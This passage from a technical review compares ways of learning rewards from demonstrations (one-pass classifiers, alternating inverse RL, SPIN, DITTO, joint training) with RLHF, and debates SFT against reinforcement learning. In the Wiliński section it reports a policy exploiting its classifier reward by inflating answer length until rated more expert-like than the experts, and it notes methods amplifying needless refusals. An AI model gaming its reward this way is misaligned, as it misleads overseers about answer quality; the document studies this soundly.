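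Sun and van der Schaar call this heterogeneity. Ordinary comparisons mostly avoid it, because the same model usually writes both answers.

If the demonstrations are compared with answers from the SFT model, the classifier is even more likely to pick up differences in style, because fine-tuning the model to imitate the expert has already removed much of the difference in quality.

Their remedy leaves the expert's text out of the classifier's training data altogether:

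1. Fine-tune the original model on the demonstrations.
2. Sample an answer to each training prompt from the original model and another from the fine-tuned one.
3. Train the classifier to tell these two sets apart, counting the fine-tuned model's answers as the good ones.
4. For a new prompt, sample *N* answers from the fine-tuned model and keep the one with the highest score.

Both sets now come from nearly the same network, so expert habits can influence the classifier only if the model picked them up. Fine-tuning passes on a good deal of style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a model on answers from three different teachers. A small classifier could then identify the teacher from the student's answers 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. In step 4, at least, a habit can affect which candidate wins only if some of the *N* candidates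 have it and others don't.

The harmlessness experiment compares the options directly. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one the model gave without random sampling, according to a separate, publicly available reward model.

| What the reward model learned from | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's answers against demonstrations | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
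| SFT model's answers against demonstrations | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Original model's answers against SFT model's | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| Human comparisons | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The first two classifiers' win rates fell by more than half as *N* grew. Uninformative classifiers would have produced flat win rates, so these two had learned to prefer something correlated with worse answers. This over-optimisation appeared especially quickly, with only ten answers to choose from.

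### Going further in the same direction

The remedy also changes what the reward means. The classifier now estimates the ratio between the model after and before fine-tuning:

$$r(x, y) \approx \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The expert's probabilities have dropped out, so the argument about reverse KL motivates the method but no longer guarantees that it approaches the expert. It rewards whatever fine-tuning made more likely, and pushes further the same way.

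Suppose the original model answers well half the time and SFT raises this to 80%. A good answer then has a reward of $\log (0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ and a bad one has $\log (0.2/0.5) = -0.92$. With the SFT model as reference and a KL penalty weight of 1, the best policy answers well 94% of the time. The method could thus outperform the expert, which pure imitation can't be expected to do.

The method also amplifies the side effects of fine-tuning, because it doesn't distinguish them from the changes the developer wanted. If fine-tuning raised needless refusals from 5% to 10%, the same calculation would raise them to 19%.

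A developer has both models, so they can also compute the ratio exactly, without a classifier. Sun and van der Schaar tried this with 50 answers to choose from. The exact version won 83.5% of cases and the classifier won 80.5%, though the margins of error overlap. Scoring every answer with both models takes more memory and computation than using a single classifier, so they recommend the exact version mainly for small models.

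### The 2024 experiments

The main experiments used Anthropic's public dialogue data, which has one set of prompts for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar trained GPT-2 on 25,600 harmlessness demonstrations and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 42,700 helpfulness demonstrations.

SFT alone did well on harmlessness, where the separate reward model scored the fine-tuned GPT-2 slightly above GPT-4's demonstrations (1.79 against 1.70). On helpfulness, it fell short of the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar attribute the difference to the variety of good answers. There are only a few ways to decline a harmful request, so covering them all has little downside, whereas a helpful answer can take many forms. This explanation fits the theory, but the two experiments also used different models, so it's hard to know how much of the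 difference comes from the task.

GPT-4 then compared three policies on each task: the SFT model alone, the SFT model with answers selected by the inferred reward, and the SFT model with answers selected by a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

| Comparison | Task | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
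|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward against SFT alone | Harmless | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| | Helpful | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Reward from comparisons against SFT alone | Harmless | 48.6% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| | Helpful | 94.3% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Inferred reward against reward from comparisons | Harmless | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| | Helpful | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

Selection clearly helps, whichever reward does the selecting. Between the two rewards, the inferred one was better on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness.

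The selection was also expensive. Training a model took 10 to 12 hours on two GPUs, while sampling and scoring with *N* set to 1,000 took 46 to 50 hours. A chatbot obviously can't write a thousand answers to every question, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what the reward can do than to a usable product. (A developer could instead use the reward in PPO, or fine-tune on the selected answers.)

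### Does this replace RLHF?

Sun and van der Schaar conclude that alignment from demonstrations is "a viable and effective alternative to RLHF". If the experiments are the evidence for this, I would be less confident than they are in calling it an "alternative".

The demonstrations came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so imitating them passes on some of the benefit of human comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar also found that fine-tuning on the preferred answers in Anthropic's comparison data barely improved the models, although those answers have the same format as demonstrations. The gains therefore seem to have depended on GPT-4's answers being good, and a developer whose only demonstrations come from ordinary contractors may not see them.

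The harmlessness data is also incomplete, because GPT-4's content filter left only 25,600 of the roughly 42,500 training prompts in Anthropic's set with an answer. The missing 40% probably include many of the most harmful requests, for which demonstrations would be most valuable. The experiment also tested GPT-2 for harmlessness alone, in answers of at most 48 tokens, so a model that refused everything could do well.

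GPT-4 was also the judge. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of overlap by comparing two judges' verdicts on the same student. If a student's own teacher gives it a win rate of 60% and another judge gives it 40%, the teacher's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. For students built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, this excess averaged 23.6% when the two judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but about zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It was largest for the smallest students, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and larger on subjective questions than on mathematics. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced it from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini.

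All the policies in the 2024 experiments had learned from GPT-4, so this bias can't fully explain the results. It could still favour the inferred reward, which selects the answers that look most like the result of training on GPT-4's output. On harmlessness, the inferred reward did better according to both GPT-4 and the separate reward model, which makes that result more credible. On helpfulness, the reward model trained on comparisons did better, even though any bias probably worked against it.

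That reward model was also a weaker baseline than it could have been, because it was trained on answers written by Anthropic's models and then used to rank answers from GPT-2 and Gemma. Training it on comparisons of the SFT models' own answers would have made the test fairer.

### Later tests on larger models

The objection about model size is the easiest to answer. In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the exact log-ratio as the reward for PPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They first fine-tuned each model on 326,000 demonstrations, then ran PPO on prompts from a different dataset. These prompts needed no demonstrations because the reward can score any answer.

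Mistral's average over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4 after PPO. Continuing SFT for six epochs instead of two lowered the average to 24.2, so the improvement didn't come from longer training alone. Three of the four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, which largely removes the worry about a biased judge.

On Llama, the score for following precise instructions rose from 28.4 to 41.5, while PPO with a public reward model trained on comparisons reached only 31.1. But accuracy on graduate-level science questions with step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. In chat, Mistral's raw win rate rose by 8.6 points but its length-adjusted win rate rose by only 3.5, which suggests that some of the raw gain came from longer answers.

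Zhang and colleagues report that the reward generalises poorly when the original model is weak, such as the small Phi-2, when the demonstrations are poor, or when SFT has overfitted. If so, the method may work better than results from the small models of 2024 suggest.

Wiliński and colleagues address the style problem differently. They compare demonstrations directly with the policy's answers, but the classifier receives only eight numbers for each answer: another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and the length. It can't learn to favor short paragraphs because none of these numbers measures paragraph length.

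Using this method to select answers gave a modest benefit. Two classifiers, one trained for adult users and one for children, ranked a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% and 91% of the time, respectively. But when they were used to pick the best of 16 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the chosen answer beat a random one in only 58.2% of decided cases. Telling an expert's answer from a model's is a different task from ranking answers by the same model, and GPT-OSS-20B's answers to a given prompt were often very similar. Selection may therefore help a strong, consistent model less than it helped Gemma 2B.

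A classifier trained only once was easy to exploit when used as the reward in reinforcement learning. It rewarded length, so the policy could raise its reward by writing longer answers that were no better. The policy started from an SFT model, and its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with an average of 532 in the demonstrations. By the end, the classifier rated the policy's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own about 92% of the time. The policy's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone.

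Removing length from the eight numbers raised the win rate to 83.7%, with the classifier still trained only once. The researchers could make this repair because they could see from the classifier's weights that length was the problem, which is much harder with a full neural network like Sun and van der Schaar's. Retraining the classifier on the policy's latest answers gave the highest win rate, 85.8%, but it brings back the alternating training that the one-pass method was meant to avoid.

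## Repeated training against the model's own answers

Several methods repeatedly retrain the reward on the policy's latest answers, the cycle that gave Wiliński and colleagues their best result.

### The two updates

Zeng and colleagues describe an alternating form of IRL that starts from an SFT model and repeats three steps:

1. Sample an answer from the current policy to each prompt in the demonstration data.
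2. Train a reward model to score each demonstration above the policy's answer to the same prompt.
3. Train the policy to score highly on that reward model, with a KL penalty.

If $\pi_t$ is the policy after *t* rounds, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters, the two updates are

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\phi \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y')\big)\big]$$

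$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_{\phi_{t+1}}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reward update uses the Bradley–Terry loss from stage two of RLHF, with the demonstration as the winner and the policy's answer as the loser. The policy update uses the objective from stage three. The loop therefore removes only the human comparisons from RLHF. With 10,000 demonstrations, each round produces 10,000 new pairs without human labeling, but the developer has to train a reward model and run reinforcement learning in every round.

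The loop comes from the search for a reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, avoid the need to list every possible answer by improving the reward in small steps. If $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$, the slope of a demonstration's log-probability is

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

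Each step raises the demonstration's reward and lowers the average reward of the policy's own answers, which can be estimated by sampling. The reward update above also passes the difference between these two rewards through $\sigma$, because training on the raw difference could increase it without limit.

In the one-pass method, comparing demonstrations directly with the model's answers failed because the classifier learned style. Repeating the training can help because once the policy writes short paragraphs like the expert's, paragraph length no longer separates the two, and the next reward model has to use some other difference. That difference could also be stylistic, so repetition doesn't guarantee that the reward will measure quality.

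### SPIN and its ceiling

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, simplify the loop with the same change of variables as DPO. They write the reward as $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, a scaled log-ratio between the new policy and the previous one. Putting this into the reward update gives the loss for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN):

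$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ the previous policy's answer. This loss trains the policy directly, so SPIN needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Ordinary DPO keeps one reference model throughout, but SPIN replaces it with the latest policy every round.

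SPIN's training signal vanishes when the policy matches the demonstrations. Suppose both describe the Moon landing as a story half the time and as a list of facts the other half. Training then favors a story over a list in a quarter of the pairs and a list over a story in another quarter, so their updates cancel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits performance.

They also work out how far each round should move the policy. If training reaches the lowest possible loss and the network can represent the result, then

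$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert who wrote the demonstrations. Suppose the expert gives a good answer 80% of the time and the policy starts at 50%. The formula gives these results:

| λ | Good answers after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 62% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
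| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | Almost 0% |

Each round multiplies the remaining gap by $1 - 1/\lambda$, if the gap is measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of good answers to bad ones). The gap therefore shrinks only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. At 0.1 the factor is −9, so each round overshoots and leaves a gap nine times as large in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 until their last round, when they raised it to 5. Their low learning rates and short training presumably kept each round well short of the minimum.

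The SPIN experiment started from a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, and reused 50,000 of their prompts. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with successive gains of 2.7, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2 points. Another epoch of SFT lowered the starting score to 57.2, so SPIN got an improvement from the demonstrations that more imitation didn't. DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4 reached 61.3. Running DPO after SPIN gave 64.1, which suggests that the comparisons still added a little.

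The shrinking gains are consistent with a ceiling set by the quality of the target data. Chen and colleagues describe this data as human, but OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues used as the target. The ceiling in this experiment was therefore the quality of a model trained with RLHF.

### SPIN against alternating IRL

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* compares SPIN with alternating IRL on UltraChat, starting from another fine-tuned Mistral 7B. It tests them on MT-Bench, where a judge model gives answers to 80 two-turn questions a score out of 10. Zeng and colleagues report the same figures in their 2026 review, so the two papers count as one experiment.

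| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one round, IRL's lead over SPIN is small and comes entirely from the second turn. After two rounds the lead is very large, but mostly because SPIN's performance fell far below that of the model it started from.

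Both methods used the DPO loss, since the researchers trained the IRL policy with online DPO to save memory. In SPIN, the preferred answer in each pair is always a demonstration, which the policy might never write. In IRL, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on demonstrations picked the best and worst for the pair. IRL therefore reinforced only text that the policy could already produce. It also generated 32 times as many answers per prompt as SPIN, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation.

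SPIN's collapse didn't affect every ability. After the second round, the model scored 63.0 on multiple-choice science questions, up from 58.1 at the start, while its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 39.9 to 24.8. Multiple-choice tests are usually graded by comparing the probabilities the model gives each option, whereas mathematics and MT-Bench require it to write an answer. It seems the model could still rank good options above bad ones but had become bad at writing answers. This fits a known weakness of the DPO loss, which can fall even when both answers in a pair become less likely and text that appears in no pair becomes more likely. The overshooting in the λ example is another possible cause.

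The collapse isn't inevitable. In Chen and colleagues' run, which used the same dataset and a similar model, the second round raised the MT-Bench score from 6.46 to 6.65. They had kept the first round's pairs in the training data, which may have kept the model stable. Their lower learning rate and larger λ can't explain the result, because they came only in later rounds. I think the comparison is good evidence that SPIN is fragile, but weaker evidence that IRL beats a well-tuned version of it. IRL still does better when each method is judged by its better run, gaining 1.23 points over two rounds against 0.71 for SPIN.

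### Summaries and variety

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* also tests IRL with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with RLHF wrote 10,000 demonstrations, and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia learned from them. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the small model's summary over the large model's in 24% of comparisons after SFT. Rounds of IRL raised this to 33%. The reward model also became better at predicting human preferences, although it was not trained on any.

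The small model's win rate stayed well below 50%, the level at which it would have matched its teacher, as expected given its much smaller size. The loop always labels the demonstration as better, but by the end the judge disagreed in about a third of cases. More of these labels become wrong as the policy gets closer to the expert.

Alternating IRL needs fresh answers in every round. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating language via scalable inverse reinforcement learning*, tried a form of IRL that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations without generating new answers. According to Zeng and colleagues, this method uses the fact that an answer is a sequence of decisions, and recovers both a reward and a policy. The trained models did well at the task and kept their answers varied, which suggests that learning a reward from demonstrations doesn't have to make answers more alike.

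### A handful of demonstrations from one person

Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for thousands of demonstrations. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) adapt the idea to fewer than ten, all from one person. Their method, DITTO (Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization), is meant to train a model to write the way that person does, for example in emails.

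DITTO starts with a short run of SFT. It then samples several answers to each prompt, takes DPO steps on pairs made from them, and samples again. Unlike SPIN, it keeps the SFT model as its reference throughout. It also keeps the answers from every earlier round and ranks everything in order, with the demonstrations first, then the latest answers, then older ones. Each training batch mixes three kinds of pair:

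- 70% compare a demonstration with one of the latest answers
- 20% compare a demonstration with an older answer
- 10% compare a newer answer with an older one

Seven demonstrations, with ten answers sampled per prompt in each of four rounds, would give 280 pairs that include a demonstration. These pairs would all reuse the same seven texts, which the policy could easily memorise. Shaikh and colleagues add comparisons between answers from different rounds to reduce this overfitting. These comparisons assume that the model improves every round, which it usually did in their experiments. If the model collapsed as SPIN did, the comparisons would label the worse answers as better.

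DITTO was tested on Mistral 7B with emails, blog posts and articles by particular authors. Its win rate averaged 11 percentage points higher than that of SFT and 20.2 points higher than that of SPIN. It beat few-shot prompting, which puts the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, by 33.4 points when the prompted model was Mistral 7B and by 18 points when it was GPT-4. In a second test, sixteen people edited GPT-4's email drafts until they were satisfied, and the edited emails served as demonstrations. DITTO beat SFT by 12 points in this test, few-shot prompting by 23.9 and the participants' own prompts by 27.9.

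DITTO suits this task partly because the user wants the same stylistic habits that misled the one-pass classifiers. The results are therefore little evidence of whether seven demonstrations could teach a model to be more accurate or safer.

Shaikh and colleagues also found that people needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as comparisons. The saving in time must be smaller, since a demonstration usually takes longer to produce than a comparison, though editing a draft is quicker than writing one from scratch.

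Their claim that DITTO can outperform the demonstrator is less convincing. They prove that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ earns more than the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^\star) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[r] \;>\; \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\alpha$, and $J$ is the reward minus that penalty. But for any policy, $J(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^\star) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star)$. Substituting this turns the condition into $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] > \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[r]$, which is the conclusion. The result is correct, but it doesn't help anyone predict when a model will outperform its demonstrator. Elsewhere in the derivation, they assume that the demonstrator already earns the highest possible average reward, which would leave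 no room for improvement beyond luck in which examples were collected.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

A developer with both kinds of data can train the reward model on both, instead of on comparisons alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, propose the objective

$$\max_\phi \; w\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

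where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of comparisons, $\pi_\phi$ is again the best policy for the reward $r_\phi$, and $w$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. The training loop is the same as in alternating IRL, except that the reward update also includes the human comparisons.

If $w = 0$, the reward no longer depends on the policy. The developer can then train the reward model first and the policy afterwards, which is RLHF. The demonstrations affect the policy only through the SFT model that RLHF starts from.

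Li and colleagues argue that joint training works better when one kind of data is scarce. In their simplest example, two answers, A and B, are equally good, so the ideal policy gives each answer half the time. The first two rows below come from their paper and use a KL weight of 1.

| Demonstrations of A | Comparisons won by A | RLHF gives A | Joint training gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 51% |
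| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 60% | 51% |
| 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 70% |

RLHF multiplies the odds from the demonstrations by the odds from the comparisons, regardless of how much data each is based on, so a chance result in the smaller dataset has its full effect. Joint training pools the counts from both datasets, which gives 56 of 110 observations in favour of A.

In the third row, which favours RLHF, writers produce A only half the time, but 90% of annotators prefer it. Similarly, people often preferred a model's summaries to those that Reddit users had written. Pooling assumes that people write an answer as often as they would choose it. When they don't, adding the demonstrations weakens the preference signal from the comparisons.

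The experiments mostly favour joint training. Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, using 10,000 preferred answers as demonstrations, and scored the results with a separate reward model. With 10,000 comparisons, joint training scored 1.19 and RLHF 0.90. With 5,000, RLHF scored 0.71 and joint training 1.17, which is still higher than RLHF's score with 10,000.

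Experiments with simulated robots show how demonstrations can make up for poor comparisons. For a hopping robot, the preferred recordings in the comparison data earned an average of 3,025 points, and the rejected ones 2,345. The demonstrations earned 3,560. The comparisons contained no examples of behaviour that good, and RLHF failed to improve on a policy cloned from the demonstrations. Joint training did better, even though it started from a random policy.

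The gains were smaller with plenty of data. Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and about 61,000 comparisons. Joint training averaged 64.8 on the same six benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, compared with 63.2 for DPO. Adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss gave 64.3, and adding a SPIN-style loss gave 64.5, so most of the benefit didn't require a separate reward model. Zephyr, the model they label "RLHF" in this comparison, was trained with DPO, so the experiment doesn't compare joint training with PPO at this size.

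The two studies' reward models can be compared because both started from the same fine-tuned Mistral. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

| Source of the reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's own probabilities | 37.3% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 74.1% | 55.9% |
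| SPIN's log-ratio, two rounds | 22.4% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 38.9% |
| Demonstrations only, two rounds of IRL | 79.6% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
| Comparisons only | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

On average, the reward learned from demonstrations alone nearly matches the one learned from comparisons, and it is much better on reasoning. On safety it is no better than guessing, possibly because few UltraChat dialogues involve harmful requests. A developer using ordinary chat demonstrations would need to add examples of refusals, or some comparisons, before relying on such a reward to detect unsafe answers.

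## What the extra stages buy: performance, generalisation and forgetting

A more accurate reward is useful only if training on it produces better answers than SFT alone. Ouyang and colleagues tested this for InstructGPT by measuring how often contractors preferred each model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

### InstructGPT against its own SFT model

GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a prefix added to each prompt to put it in an instruction-following mode, then the SFT model, and the models trained with PPO did best. Two of the researchers had found the prefix by competing for an hour each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's about 73% of the time, to prompted GPT-3's 71% and to plain GPT-3's 85%. If SFT beats prompting, InstructGPT should win less often against the SFT model than against prompted GPT-3, but the margins of error for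 those two figures (2 and 4 points) overlap. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, ranked the models similarly.

The 73% is the best single measure of what RLHF added, but it doesn't hold human effort constant. InstructGPT also learned from rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't test what would have happened if the contractors had spent that effort writing more demonstrations. The budget experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues come closer to that test, and in them adding comparisons gave better results once the budget exceeded about 1,000 examples.

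The safety results are less clear. On prompts meant to draw out toxic text, the SFT model was the least toxic of the models tested, but its continuations also fitted the prompts worst and contractors liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate answers, in which case its low toxicity isn't much of an achievement. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did, because RLHF had made it better at following instructions.

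Kirk and colleagues compared the methods more systematically in 2023, on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF generalised better than SFT to new kinds of input, but its outputs were less varied.

### New rules for a card game

The title of Chu, Zhai and colleagues' 2025 paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the slogan of the later dispute. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that accepts text and images, then trained that checkpoint further with either SFT or PPO, using equal computation for each. A program checked the answers, so the experiment involved no human preferences.

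One task was a game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. For example, a king, an 8, a 5 and an ace make 24 under the training rule, because 10 + 8 + 5 + 1 = 24. Under the test rule that sum is 27, so the model needs another solution, such as (13 − 8) × 5 − 1. The other task was navigating city streets. Training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left". Further tests changed only the visual input, either the colour of the cards' suits or the city.

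| Task | What changed in the test | Shared starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face-card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | Face-card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, images | Suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
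| Navigation, images | City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In every row, reinforcement learning helped and extra SFT hurt. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model had learned to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. Forgetting how to navigate would be unlikely to cause such a steep drop.

Reinforcement learning depended heavily on SFT here, which the slogan leaves out. Without any SFT, the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract a result, and every run failed. When PPO started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, the model stuck to the training rule and never recovered. Letting the policy try again after the program's feedback also helped considerably. In the text card game, performance under the new rule improved by 6.0 points when training allowed ten attempts, but by only 0.5 with one.

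### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning is also often said to preserve more of the model's old abilities. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) summarises work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), which attributes forgetting under SFT to training on text that the model wouldn't have written itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting correlates with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original.

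Two equally accurate models can be at different distances from the original model. Suppose the original explains the Moon landing with a correct story 30% of the time, a correct list of facts 10% of the time and a mistaken account the other 60%, while the expert always writes lists.

| | Correct story | Correct list | Mistaken account | KL divergence from new model to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
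| Original model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Keeps only its correct answers | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Copies the expert | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Both trained models always answer correctly, but the one that copies the expert has also stopped telling stories, an unintended change. Karan and colleagues prove that, among models that never give an unacceptable answer, the closest to the original is the one that keeps the original's acceptable answers in the same proportions. Stage three's optimum approaches this model when the reward is binary (right or wrong) and the KL penalty is small.

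Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related difference in how the two methods weight answers. If $y^\star$ is the demonstration, the SFT update can be written as a reinforcement learning update on the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

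The fraction acts as the reward. It is one divided by the demonstrated text's probability if the model writes exactly that text, and zero otherwise. "Some Moon rocks", with a probability of 0.1, would get a reward of 10, and a demonstration with a probability of one in a million would get a reward of a million. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such factor, so it rarely learns from answers the model rarely writes, whereas SFT learns from them every time. One proposed correction, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the token's predicted probability, so very unlikely tokens count for less.

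### SFT that gets worse before it gets better

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some reported failures of SFT came from stopping training too early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger Qwen3 model had written the solutions, including long chains of reasoning, and a program had removed those with wrong answers. The table shows how the model performed over eight epochs on abilities it wasn't directly trained on.

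| Test | Before training | Step 20 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 37.8 | 74.4 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

When Ren and colleagues trained for one epoch (80 steps), they reproduced an earlier one-epoch study's finding that SFT on mathematics barely transfers. The length of answers to coding problems rose from 765 tokens to about 22,000 at step 40, then fell to 12,500. This suggests that the model learns to reason at length before it learns to reason well.

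Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9 on graduate-level science, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8. InstructGPT's SFT model also benefited from many passes over its data.

The recovery also depended on the data and the model. When the model was trained on human-written solutions to the same problems, which varied in quality, the coding score fell from 37.5 to 20.4 and stayed there. Reasoning traces from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game above, raised the score on a standard mathematics test from 77.8 to 91.5, while real mathematics solutions with the reasoning removed raised it only to 82.4. This suggests the model had learned procedures it could use elsewhere, such as checking a result and backing up after a mistake. The smallest Qwen3 model, with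 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse. Recovery was also incomplete for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1, which improved greatly at code but ended at 42.3 on precise instructions, down from 55.2.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 66.0 against 19.7 on competition mathematics and 63.3 against 51.2 on graduate-level science. They warn against treating this as a general ranking, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to how the reward is set up. Another reason for caution is that the SFT model had a stronger teacher, while the GRPO model had to discover good solutions by itself.

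### Giving SFT as much data as reinforcement learning

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparison is also uneven because GRPO typically trains on several answers to each prompt, while SFT trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other sets of questions, covering subjects such as science, planning and medicine.

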